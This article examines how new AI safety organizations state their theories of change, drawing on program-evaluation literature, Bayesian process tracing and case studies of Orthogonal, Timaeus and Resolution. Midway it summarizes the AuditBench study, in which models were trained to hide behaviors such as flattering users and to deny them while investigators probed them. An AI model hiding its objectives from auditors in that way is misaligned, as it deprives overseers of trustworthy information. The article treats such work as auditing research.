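# Vague and untestable theories of change in new AI safety organizations

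## What a theory of change is and why new safety organizations are asked for one

A theory of change is an organization's account of how each step of its work causes the next and leads to the result it wants, including the assumptions each step depends on. Charities, aid agencies and government departments write them to plan their programs and evaluate them afterwards. AI safety organizations, which try to lower the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, write them too, often because a funder wants to know how a paper or a training course would make anyone safer. Many of these organizations are small and began in 2021 or later. Funders and critics have found many of their theories of change too vague to guide the work or evaluate it.

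### The parts of a theory of change

Carol Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) describes a job-training program that teaches disadvantaged young people to dress for work, arrive on time, get along with supervisors and practice a trade. Its sponsors want them to get steady jobs and so stay away from crime, welfare and drugs. Weiss listed fifteen small steps between the classroom and a steady job, any of which can fail. The young people have to hear about the course, sign up and keep coming, and the trainers have to keep coming too. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist in the trade, employers have to hire the graduates, and the graduates have to stay in the jobs.

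In this example, the work is the teaching. The output is what the program itself produces, a young person with skills. An intermediate outcome is a change in what others do or can do, such as an employer's decision to hire that person. It comes between the output and the final result, which is steady employment. Each step in the chain is called a link. HM Treasury's *The Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's official guidance on evaluation, uses very similar terms. Its chain runs from inputs through outputs and outcomes to impact, with assumptions about who takes the program up, how their behavior changes at first, and what benefits or side effects follow.

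Authors differ a little on what counts as an assumption. Patricia Rogers's UNICEF brief *Theory of Change* (2014) uses the word for conditions that a program needs but does not control, which would include job vacancies but not the punctuality of trainers. Weiss did not make this distinction, but it is useful because it separates two ways a program can fail. In Rogers's example, a program coaches officials so that they can write a new policy, but no policy appears. If the coaching was bad, that is implementation failure, and the remedy is better coaching. If the coaching was fine but powerful organizations opposed the policy, the officials' lack of skill was not the obstacle. Rogers calls this theory failure, and the remedy is to rethink the whole strategy. Someone who records only the final result cannot tell which failure occurred.

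Job training shows that a theory of change can look sensible on paper and still produce small effects. According to Weiss, even the best programs raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Policy circles celebrated a San Diego program because about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had work after two years, and some of that gap had faded by the five-year follow-up. One rival explanation for youth unemployment is that entry-level jobs are scarce, in which case even a perfectly run course would do little.

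A theory of change explains how an organization's work is supposed to lead to its intended result. It is easy to confuse with a mission statement, which names that result, or a research agenda, which names the questions and methods the organization has chosen to work on. Suppose a laboratory's mission is to prevent AI catastrophes and its agenda is to find the internal signals that accompany deception in language models. The mission and agenda don't specify who would use such a signal, or for what. The laboratory's theory of change could be that it publishes a detector, a developer runs the detector before releasing a model, the detector catches a deceptive model that other tests missed, and the developer holds that model back. If a regulator ran the detector instead, the laboratory would have a different theory of change even with the same mission and agenda.

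An organization can also hold several theories at once. Weiss gives the example of a counseling program, which may help a young woman because the counselor gives her insight, serves as a role model, passes on practical information about jobs, or refers her elsewhere. Weiss advised evaluators to follow all the plausible routes and to drop one only when the evidence showed that its effects had faded out.

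### Origin in program evaluation

Weiss wrote her essay for the Aspen Institute, an American policy organization, about community initiatives that tried to reform schools, social services and housing in poor neighborhoods all at once, an approach that dated back to the early 1960s. Evaluators had measured many outcomes, such as school attendance and unemployment, and later studied how staff ran the programs, but in her view they had done little to examine the assumptions behind them. She proposed writing down the assumptions in as much detail as possible, then collecting data on each to see which step in the reasoning failed.

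Weiss did not claim to have invented the idea, and cited her own 1972 textbook and other evaluators who had worked along the same lines. Her essay was still influential. Sharon Rallis, a former student of Weiss and former president of the American Evaluation Association, calls it a classic. Britain's aid department, DFID, had been working formally with theories of change since 2010, according to its *Review of the use of ‘Theory of Change’ in international development* (2012). *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, notes that government agencies and private foundations increasingly require logic models (diagrams of the same chain) and evaluation plans. So when AI safety founders began looking for money, philanthropic funders already routinely asked for a theory of change.

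Looking back ten years after a 1997 chapter by Weiss, Rogers found in *Theory-Based Evaluation* that theories of change were common but often simplistic. Weiss had warned in 1995 that they might prove "too general and loosely constructed to allow for clear-cut testing".

### Why lower AI risk is hard to observe

Weiss distrusted final outcomes as a measure even for neighborhood programs. A program that reaches a few hundred people barely changes the statistics of a whole community, and many other things change them too, such as a recession or a new government scheme. Nobody knows how long a program's effects take to appear, and few agencies collect data at the level where the program works.

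All of these problems are worse in AI safety. A city can track its unemployment rate, but a safety organization wants to prevent a catastrophe, and there is no regular statistic for catastrophes averted. Some of the harms may arise only in the future, which, as Campos and Schiff point out, limits useful feedback on which strategies work. AI developers, governments and other safety groups also affect the same risk.

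The absence of an AI catastrophe would be very weak evidence that a particular safety organization had helped prevent one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 10 percent without the organization and 9.9 percent with it, which would be an enormous achievement for a small group. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then 90 percent without the organization and 90.1 percent with it, so that outcome is only about 1.001 times as likely if the work succeeded as if it did nothing. Even if the group halved the risk single-handedly, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise only from 90 to 95 percent, so the evidence would still be weak.

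When a program's final impact will come too late for the evaluation, the usual solution, which Rogers recommends, is to use intermediate outcomes as markers of success. This works best when earlier research has already shown that the intermediate outcome leads to the final one. In Weiss's example, researchers evaluating an anti-smoking program can stop once they know how many people quit, because others have long since shown that quitting improves health. AI safety has no equivalent evidence. An organization can find out whether a developer adopted its test, but there is no record of past catastrophes from which to work out how many catastrophes such tests prevent. The final step, from adoption to prevention, therefore remains a matter of argument, however good the data on the earlier steps.

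Funders have to rely more on the written theory of change when they assess a new AI safety organization than when they assess a job training program. If a job training program's theory is muddled, a funder can still look up how many trainees have jobs.

### The new organizations and the case for more of them

New AI safety organizations do research, test AI models, advise on policy or train people to do these things. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), started in May 2023 with eight people and has grown to around forty. Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, got its first funding in August 2023. BlueDot Impact has run courses since 2022. The Center for AI Policy lobbied for legislation in Washington.

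*GiveWell for AI safety*, written to guide donors, started from a field of more than fifty nonprofits and found that dividing them into technical and governance groups did not work well. Dividing them by theory of change worked better. Some groups build checks that a model should pass before release, some develop techniques to make models safer, and some help the other groups. A few still did not fit neatly. For example, the outputs of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, could plausibly go in all four quadrants of the resulting chart. *GiveWell for AI safety* then listed thirteen nonprofits whose work bore on making superintelligent systems safe, eight of which had fewer than ten full-time staff.

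The best-known argument for founding more AI safety organizations is Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). Hobbhahn had just co-founded Apollo Research and declared his bias at the outset. He argued that existing organizations and training programs were rejecting many people who he thought could contribute, and were not growing fast enough to absorb them. He estimated that there were 2 to 20 times as many talented people as places, depending on how much mentoring organizations were prepared to provide, but admitted that he had no solid method for this estimate. He compared the 100 to 500 people then working full-time on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project and the 400,000 who worked on the Apollo program.

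Hobbhahn also thought that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations folded. Their staff would have learned something and could move on, and many would otherwise have contributed nothing or joined teams that make AI more capable. But a new safety organization could also end up making AI more capable itself. Hobbhahn mentioned that OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy, then the field's main funder, and became one of the biggest developers of the technology. He answered that an organization with less than about $50 million could not train models near the frontier anyway, and that funders could favor leaders with a record of caring about safety.

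The most important part of Hobbhahn's essay for theories of change is his reply to people who said the field needed great research agendas more than organizations. He did not think a new group needed a great agenda at the start. It could replicate or extend other people's work for a year or so and develop its own ideas later, and he would fund fairly junior researchers for a year on a "somewhat reasonable plan". This is a theory of change for founding organizations in general, in which more places to work lead to more researchers and so to more safety research. It does not explain how any particular group's research would lower risk, and a founder who followed the advice would reasonably begin without knowing.

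In the comments on *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator instead*, one person called the lack of organizations possibly the biggest bottleneck in the field. Another replied that technical research was short of people able to manage it, so a new organization would compete with the existing ones. Hobbhahn had expected a version of this objection and argued that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that new organizations give them somewhere to do it, but neither side offered data.

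### Who pays

Private philanthropy pays for most of these groups. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made about $400 million in public AI safety grants in 2025, more than two-thirds of the main funders' total.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
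| Longview Philanthropy (mostly advises large donors) | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn's money) | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation (AI resilience work) | none | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4M |

These numbers are rough because several of the 2026 figures are extrapolated from the first half of the year and some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient funds a group that then makes its own grants. Grant sizes differ as much as the budgets. Coefficient's 226 grants in 2025 averaged nearly $1.8 million, while the 234 made through Manifund, an open funding platform, averaged about $26,000. A founder may therefore need one account of their theory of change to persuade an individual to risk a few thousand dollars, and later another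 that will hold up when a foundation with seventy staff on AI safety examines it.

Many people in this field describe their giving, and the research it supports, as hits-based, meaning that they accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes. In an appeal for its 2026 program, Manifund argues that a few successes can therefore prove the value of the whole. Its main example is Timaeus, to which its grantmakers gave $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, and the merged organization won $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund treats the first grant as if it were an investor's stake and calculates that it grew 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million its grantmakers had given away in total.

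A hit is harder to identify in grantmaking than in investing, where a stake has a price because somebody will buy it. The 53-fold return measures how much a later funder was willing to give, and that funder could not observe the reduction in risk either. The return is decent evidence that Manifund's grantmakers spotted a group that experts would later rate highly, but it doesn't show whether Timaeus has made a catastrophe less likely.

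Legibility, or how easily an outsider such as a funder can understand and judge a piece of work, matters a good deal in such a market. A half-finished mathematical framework is much less legible than a briefing for a named ministry, though it might turn out to be worth more. Small donors have the most trouble judging work. According to *GiveWell for AI safety*, those on Manifund often have only the organization's own appeal for funds to go on, sometimes along with the discouraging fact that nobody else has funded it.

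### The available evidence

Nobody appears to have counted how many new AI safety organizations have vague theories of change. The evidence is scattered across founding announcements, retrospectives, critiques and funders' published criteria, and each kind of document has its slant. Founders write announcements while raising money, retrospectives come mostly from people with results to report, and critics pick the cases that bother them.

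*GiveWell for AI safety* comes closest to a survey, but it reflects about twenty hours' thought by one person, who relied on what an outside donor could easily find online. That person praised Redwood Research, a technical group, for having several public accounts of how its work might help align superintelligence, and wished that more organizations had them. This suggests that public accounts were scarce, but private ones may be less so. Weiss observed that shrewd community leaders do not always want to reveal their full plans, and Rogers noted that a published strategy can help an advocacy campaign's opponents. A group that lobbies against the wishes of large AI companies might have a clear theory of change and good reason to keep it off its website.

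## What makes a theory of change testable

In *Applying a Theory of Change Approach* (1998), James Connell and Anne Kubisch wrote about the same kind of neighborhood program as Weiss, and said that evaluators need a theory of change to be plausible, doable and testable. A theory is plausible if evidence and common sense suggest that the activities will lead to the outcomes. It is doable if the program can get the money, people and political support it requires. It is testable if it is specific and complete enough for an evaluator to track the program's progress credibly.

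In their experience, people had the most trouble with the middle of the chain. They agreed easily on long-term outcomes, which were too broad to argue over, and could describe their first steps, but they struggled to connect the two. When asked what they expected to be doing in the fifth year, they often answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you."

Ambiguity can also hide disagreement. A funder and the director of a local agency may both want agencies to collaborate, but the funder means joint staff and pooled budgets, while the director only expects agencies to refer more clients to each other. Connell and Kubisch compared an ambiguous theory to a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever is on their minds in an inkblot. The two sides discover their disagreement when they have to divide the money or decide what to measure.

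Connell and Kubisch wanted people to commit to a theory of change in advance. Evaluators and staff are good at explaining afterwards why a program worked or failed, so those explanations are weak evidence. They also wanted people to decide beforehand how much change would be enough, as when a school reform aims for fewer than 15 students per adult in core lessons. If the activities and the changes both reached the predicted levels, and nothing obvious outside the program could explain the results, they thought funders and residents should accept that the program had worked. They admitted that the most skeptical researchers would still want a randomized control group. AI safety organizations also have difficulty providing one, since there are only a handful of leading AI developers and nobody can randomly assign half of them to use a new safety tool.

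### Checking whether an evaluation is possible

Before paying for an evaluation, evaluators sometimes check whether a program is ready for one, which they call an evaluability assessment. Rick Davies's *Planning Evaluability Assessments* (2013), a review for DFID that drew on 133 documents, traces the practice to the work of Joseph Wholey, an American evaluator, in the 1970s. Many evaluations in that period found no effect, or a negative one, for reasons that had little to do with whether the underlying idea was sound. Some programs existed mostly on paper. Others had "grant goals", or stakeholders who disagreed about the goals. Davies also cites a 2012 account of Dutch aid that judged two-thirds of the evaluations of private-sector programs unusable, for reasons that included vague objectives and missing baseline data.

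Davies separates evaluability in principle, which depends on the program's design, from evaluability in practice, which depends on whether anyone can get the data. Suppose a small group is building a tool to detect hidden objectives in AI models. The group expects that the tool will work, that a developer will adopt it, and that adoption will prevent a harmful deployment. Adoption is easy to evaluate in principle, because a developer either runs the tool or doesn't. In practice, the developer may keep its testing procedures secret, and then the group needs a disclosure agreement to find out whether the tool is being used.

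DFID paid an average of £4,000 for assessments that relied on documents alone, and each took about five days. Davies found little systematic evidence that these assessments work, but at that price a modest improvement in the later evaluation would cover the cost. He treated a low score as a measure of difficulty and advised against a fixed pass mark in most cases.

### Five faults that critics confuse

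A critic who calls the detector group's theory of change bad could mean at least five different things.

A theory of change is vague if, for example, an organization writes only that its tool will "support safer AI development". Readers can't tell who is supposed to use the tool or what they would do with the results. A vague theory is usually hard to test, because people can't agree on which observations would count against it.

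A precise theory can still be untestable. For example, a group might predict that its tool will expose a hidden objective in a superintelligent system in 2040, but nothing observable today would provide much evidence for or against that prediction. The group could look for an earlier prediction that rests on the same assumptions, such as one about how well the tool works on current models.

An untested theory of change is one that somebody could check but nobody has. It is normal for a new organization to have one, and this is a fault only if the theory stays untested. The organization can fix this by running the test, and rewriting the theory would not help.

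A theory can be clear but implausible. If the group says that a large developer will cancel its flagship model on the word of three outsiders, everyone understands the claim and most people will doubt it. Davies similarly distinguishes a good theory of change from one that can be evaluated. An evaluator can test a clear theory and find that people don't behave as it predicted, while a correct theory may be so badly expressed that someone has to rewrite it before anyone can evaluate it.

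Finally, the group may withhold its theory from outsiders. TASO's *Process tracing*, a British guide for evaluators in higher education, distinguishes evidence that is unavailable from evidence that contradicts a claim. Unavailable evidence limits confidence in a claim but doesn't show that it is false. Likewise, a donor who hasn't seen the group's theory shouldn't assume that it is bad, but shouldn't be very confident in it either. The group could fix this by showing the theory to a few funders in private, though that wouldn't help if the theory itself is vague.

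### The probability of a chain

The detector group's theory has three links. Assume that the tool has a 0.5 chance of working. If it works, the chance that a developer adopts it is 0.4. If it works and a developer adopts it, the chance that this prevents a harmful deployment is 0.3. The chance of impact along this path is the product:

P(impact) = P(works) × P(adopted, given that it works) × P(prevents harm, given that it works and a developer adopts it)

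= 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

The 0.4 is the chance of adoption if the tool works. This condition matters because a developer might be much more willing to adopt a tool that works than one that fails.

The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows where effort could help. Even if the group became certain that its tool worked, the product of the probabilities would rise only to 0.12, because adoption and prevention would be as doubtful as before. If a theory leaves out adoption, that link still has a probability, but the reader doesn't know what the founder thinks it is.

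### How much an observation should change the estimate

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to explain single cases, such as the outbreak of a particular war, from evidence about how events unfolded. It suits a new organization, which is also a single case. Andrew Bennett's *Process Tracing with Bayes* (2014) explains its logic through Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for updating beliefs. The rule needs three numbers: the probability *p* that a claim is true before the observation, the probability *a* of the observation if the claim is true, and the probability *b* of the same observation if the claim is false. Then

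belief after the observation = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The likelihood ratio is *a*, the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by *b*, its probability if the claim is false. When the ratio is one, the observation should not change belief in the claim. In Bennett's example, belief in a claim starts at 0.40, and the evidence has a probability of 0.20 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, a ratio of 4. Finding the evidence raises belief to 0.73. Failing to find it lowers belief only to 0.36, because the evidence was unlikely to turn up whether or not the claim was true.

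Suppose the detector group publishes a post about its tool and the post becomes popular. Good tools attract readers, but so do good writing and an alarming topic. Say the chance of a popular post is 0.7 if the tool works and 0.6 if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.17, so the probability that the tool works rises from 0.5 to 0.54, and the chance of impact rises from 0.06 to 0.065. The post may have been worth writing for other reasons, but its popularity should hardly change a funder's mind.

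A blind test is much more informative. Another group plants hidden objectives in some models and asks investigators to find them with the tool, without telling them the answers. Suppose a working tool passes with probability 0.8 and a useless one with probability 0.1. A pass raises the probability that the tool works to 0.89, and a failure lowers it to 0.18. If nothing else changes, the chance of impact becomes 0.107 after a pass and 0.022 after a failure, almost a fivefold difference.

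Process tracers classify tests by how much passing or failing them affects a claim. A straw-in-the-wind test, like the popular post, is weak evidence either way. Failing a hoop test badly weakens a claim, but passing it gives little support. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing it weakens the claim only slightly. A doubly decisive test strongly supports a claim that passes and badly weakens one that fails. The table applies these categories to the detector, using invented probabilities.

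| Observation | Probability if the tool works | Probability if it doesn't | Belief that it works: seen / not seen | Chance of impact: seen / not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular post (straw in the wind) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.065 / 0.051 |
| Tool finds an objective its own makers planted (hoop) | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.074 / 0.013 |
| Tool exposes a hidden objective in a released model, and the developer confirms it (smoking gun) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.95 / 0.47 | 0.114 / 0.057 |
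| Pass in a blind test (close to doubly decisive) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 / 0.18 | 0.107 / 0.022 |

Evaluators rarely get doubly decisive evidence, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods. When they look for weaker evidence, Befani warns in *Practical solutions to common problems*, they may favor evidence they would love to see and neglect evidence whose absence would hurt the theory. A founder has an even stronger reason to do this, because a confirmed discovery in a released model is good to announce, while few people would announce that the tool had missed an objective its own makers had planted.

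A group can't easily make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it. In this example, it would need fourteen popular posts to match one pass in the blind test, even if each post's success were independent of the others. Posts by the same people for the same readers are far from independent. Bennett notes more generally that evidence wholly determined by earlier evidence adds nothing, and that evidence bearing on the same rival explanation has diminishing returns.

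Evidence that seems to fit a theory can count against it if a rival theory predicts that evidence more strongly. Suppose a developer warmly praises the detector after trying it. The detector may be good, but a developer that wants a clean report might be even happier with one that finds nothing.

Some guesswork remains, because Bennett accepts that social scientists usually have to start from subjective probabilities, but strong evidence brings people with different starting points closer together. If a skeptic gives the tool a 0.2 chance of working and an enthusiast gives it 0.8, the popular post moves them to 0.23 and 0.82, almost as far apart as before. A pass in the blind test would instead move them to 0.67 and 0.97, which halves the gap.

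The group also can't expect a fair test to raise its estimate on average. It has a 0.45 chance of passing, and the average of its estimates after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance of each, is the 0.06 it started with. The test is useful because the group learns which estimate applies while it can still change its plans, though that won't reassure a founder whose next grant depends on the result.

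### A real test with planted behaviors

Tests much like the invented one exist. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors each, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An automated investigator, itself a language model, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

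The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the target to continue. Tools that examined the network's internal workings helped with some models but did less well overall.

The 35.5 percent figure shows why the pass mark in a blind test matters. If the detector group set it at a third of the planted objectives, a useless tool would often pass, because investigators could find that many just by chatting with the model. The 0.1 probability of a useless tool passing only makes sense if the pass mark is well above what investigators achieve without the tool.

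Results also depend on which models are tested, so a group that chose its own test models could get almost any result it wanted. The best tool reached 86.6 percent on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, none of the twelve tools improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine did worse.

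Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which surfaced good evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simpler version of the best tool, the investigator never used it. In other cases, it saw relevant evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. The claim that a tool works therefore involves two steps: getting evidence from the model, and reaching a correct judgment from that evidence. More capable investigators may narrow the gap between the two, but a theory of change that treats them as a single step would not reveal it.

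The larger worry is that success with planted behaviors may not carry over to objectives that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit, because deliberate, narrow training leaves traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites another study in which interpretability results on such models depended strongly and unpredictably on how researchers had trained them. In the invented example, suppose a tool that is useless on natural objectives passes the planted test 40 percent of the time instead of 10. A pass then raises belief only to 0.67, and the chance of impact only to 0.08. A pass is still better evidence than a popular post, but much weaker than it was at the 10 percent rate.

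### Rewriting a vague plan

A vague version of the detector group's theory might read:

> We build tools that make advanced AI systems more transparent, so that the AI community can develop them safely.

Almost nothing that happens in the next two years could contradict this. A testable version is longer and less inspiring:

> Our tool helps investigators find hidden objectives in models. By next June, another group will prepare twenty models, ten with planted objectives, using at least two training methods, and will keep the answers from us. Investigators with our tool should identify at least seven of the ten objectives, and at least three more than investigators without it. They should raise a false alarm on at most one of the ten clean models. By the following June, at least one of three developers we have named to our funders should run the tool routinely before release and have a written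 rule for delaying a release when the tool finds a hidden objective. If the tool fails the blind test, we will stop developing this version. If it passes and no developer adopts it, we will find out why before we build more features.

The limit on false alarms is needed because a tool could avoid every miss by flagging every model. The word "routinely" excludes a single trial by a friend at a developer. Requiring a named kind of outside body to use the tool by a certain date tests adoption. If a developer met this requirement after the tool had passed the original blind test, the chance of impact would rise to about 0.27, assuming that developers are no more likely to adopt a working tool than a useless one.

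Most of the remaining doubt would be about prevention. A written rule for delaying releases is some evidence for that link, and not having one would be worrying, but a developer under commercial pressure might ignore its own rule.

A group that fails a test will sometimes have a good excuse, such as that the models were too small for the tool to work properly. TASO advises that the more someone changes a theory after contrary evidence, the more important it is to derive and test new predictions. The detector group could reasonably ask for another trial on larger models, provided it says beforehand what result would count as a second failure.

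### Plans with several routes to success

Some people object to multiplying the probabilities of links at all. Their usual example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages, and his chance on prediction markets was 75 percent. Multiplying 50 percent for each of the two remaining stages would have given 25 percent. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concluded that the method was doomed because anyone can drive a probability toward zero by dividing an event into enough stages.

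Multiplying the probabilities of each link can make a plan look less likely to succeed than it is. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so a cautious assessor who gives every link 0.8 will arrive at 0.51 for a plan with three links and 0.11 for the same plan divided into ten. People also fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had gone well. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out that they neglect alternative ways of reaching a stage, too. This seems particularly relevant to safety organizations, whose work might help in ways that the founders did not plan.

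The product formula is correct for a single path, and a plan with several paths should write down each one. Suppose a regulator might also require the detector. If the tool works, say there is a 0.2 chance of such a requirement, and then a 0.4 chance that it prevents a harmful deployment, which gives this route a 0.08 chance of success. The developer's route, also assuming the tool works, has a 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 chance. If the two routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.88 × 0.92), or about 0.19. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance that the tool works gives about 0.095. The developer's route alone gives 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, which understates the plan's chance of success by more than a third.

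Both routes need a working tool, so the blind test matters to both. A pass raises the combined figure to 0.17 and a failure lowers it to 0.035. If the group also hopes to help by training researchers who later join a developer, that route might work even if the tool fails, but it needs its own links and evidence.

Adding the probabilities of many routes can mislead people as badly as multiplying the probabilities of many links. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* notes that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each route will end up with a very high total. People seldom do the sum and instead say that there are many ways the work could help, which leaves the overestimate unstated. If the detector group says this, a funder can reasonably ask it to name two or three of those ways.

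## How founders describe the path from their work to lower risk

The invented detector group named its users, set two deadlines and said when it would give up. Real founders usually know less when they announce an organization, but a reader can still check any founding statement for the same things: what the organization will produce, who will use it, what those users will do differently and by when, and what result would show that the plan was wrong.

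Four organizations published enough to answer at least some of these questions: the Nonlinear Fund (2021), Orthogonal and Timaeus (both 2023), and Resolution (2026). These four are likely to be clearer than average, because founders who publish a long explanation have probably thought more about it than founders who don't.

### Finding good ideas and funding them

The Nonlinear Fund planned to look for promising AI safety projects and make them happen. Spartz (2021) wrote in *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* that analysts would list ideas in a spreadsheet, score them on criteria such as cost-effectiveness, and search for reasons to reject each one. Advisers would check the work for hidden dangers. The fund would then carry out the best ideas through grants, advocacy, new organizations or requests for proposals.

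Spartz argued that a foundation officer with a good idea for a project nobody is doing yet often can't find a competent group to fund, but that a request for proposals offering, say, up to $200,000 might bring one forward. This is a fairly clear theory of change for a method of grantmaking. The fund left open what the grants would pay for because it was "means neutral", or willing to use whatever method suited the idea. It also had no set timeline for making grants.

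An organization that exists to compare ideas can reasonably be neutral about means. But the spreadsheet method came from Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts charities in global poverty and animal welfare. An analyst can look up how many deaths a vaccine prevents, but the score for the last step in an AI safety project, from its results to lower risk, would be a guess.

The most popular comment pointed out that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research. Spartz replied that the fund would keep to non-technical projects for now and, when pressed for an example, suggested finding personal assistants for leading AI safety experts. This example has a better theory of change than the announcement because it specifies the users, and someone could check within a few months whether the experts had kept their assistants and spent more time on research.

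Another commenter tried to reconstruct the fund's theory of change in three steps: analysts find opportunities, the fund turns the best into projects, and the projects reduce existential risk from AI. The commenter asked whether there was a fuller version that named the intended audiences and explained how each kind of project would help, but thought the short one might be enough at such an early stage. They later noticed that the fund's website had more detail. A short version seems reasonable for an organization that launched two days earlier. It would be less reasonable a few years later, because most disputes in AI safety are about the third step.

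### Working backward from a saved world

Orthogonal, a small research group, published a much more explicit theory of change in 2023. The group works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems behave. Its founders started with an at least remotely plausible story of how the world avoids destruction by AI, then worked back to the research that story requires, a method they called backchaining.

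In Orthogonal's story, researchers first write a goal for an AI entirely in mathematics, because an AI might reinterpret a goal expressed in human concepts as it learns. The goal is good enough if a computer with unlimited computing power would act desirably when pursuing it. Researchers then design an AI with realistic computing power that pursues the goal well enough. Large AI companies might merge and help at this stage. Finally, the AI improves itself far beyond human abilities and saves the world. Orthogonal thought this would work in perhaps fewer than 10 percent of possible futures, but that those would make up most of the futures in which anyone survives.

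This account was specific enough for readers to see exactly where they disagreed, and several objected immediately. One doubted that anybody could reduce morality to a formula, and others doubted that a powerful AI has to be an agent with a single coherent goal.

The theory is hard to test early. Its most important prediction is about what a superintelligent system will do after somebody switches it on, and by then nobody can revise the plan. One commenter wanted to see the method work on easier problems first, such as an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible, or one that accepts correction. Orthogonal replied that it had changed its proposed goal, known as QACI, so that weaker systems could in principle produce something useful, such as written advice. It rejected the diamond test because it thought defining a diamond in terms of physics was harder than alignment.

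Mathematicians can test the first link early by looking for a case in which the proposed goal recommends something terrible. One such case would rule out that formula, but Orthogonal could write another and keep its agenda. The founders did not say how many failed formulas would change their minds.

One supporting argument from the founders was impossible to test. They said there is no powerful goal-directed AI today because everyone dies in the worlds where somebody builds it without aligning it. If that were true, survivors would see no such AI whether it was easy or hard to build, so its absence is almost no evidence either way.

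### From phase transitions to a portfolio of bets

Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn and why they work on new data. In *Announcing Timaeus* (2023), van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel started from the hypothesis that neural networks form many of their important internal structures in phase transitions, which are relatively sudden changes during training. Researchers who could detect and understand these transitions might build evaluation tools that would prevent models from developing dangerous capabilities or values.

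The founders also published the strongest criticism they knew of, which was that although phase transitions certainly happen in neural networks, nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment work. The approach was worth pursuing only if many important structures formed through phase transitions, and finding out whether they did was one of the group's top priorities. This is close to what Connell and Kubisch wanted, since the founders said in advance which assumption might be false and promised to check it.

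Van Wingerden and colleagues warned that simple measurements might miss transitions that exist. They may well be right, but a failed search could then mean either that transitions are rare or that the measurements are inadequate. Starting with small networks, where researchers can prove that transitions occur, would help distinguish these explanations. The founders did not say how long they would search larger networks before giving up.

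The founders said much less about the later links and named nobody who would use the evaluation tools. They hoped to raise $1–5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went as they expected, but did not say what results they expected. Their second route to lower risk was to bring established scientists into the field, partly through a course at the University of Melbourne.

After four months, Timaeus said it was uncertain whether the theory's central quantities could be estimated at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models, and described this as one of its main uncertainties. Daniel Murfet, the research director, later reported that papers published in 2024 had verified key predictions and that key techniques now worked on models with billions of parameters. This is the group's own account, and it is some evidence that the science works but much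 weaker evidence that a developer will use the result. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), a podcast interview, Timaeus's director described a more specific use, which was to tell when a model's benchmark score predicts its behavior after deployment.

Timaeus did merge, as reported, but only in a loose sense. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, formed a new nonprofit called Sequent. They renamed it Resolution two weeks after the launch because a formal verification start-up was already using the name Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Resolution's founding team includes Hoogland, Murfet and van Wingerden, three of the people who led Timaeus at its launch.

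The new organization's founders hope that several lines of research, any of which could fail, will give them good reasons to believe a superintelligent system will be safe before anybody trains it. One kind of result would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. They plan to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They do not expect to prove it for neural networks themselves. How much confidence carries over from the theorem to the real system is important to the plan, and the launch post has no estimate of it.

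In other respects, this theory is the clearest of the four about how the work would be used. AI companies would change how they train models, perhaps in the near term. The founders also admitted that no theory nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier, and that doing so in two or three years would be immensely difficult.

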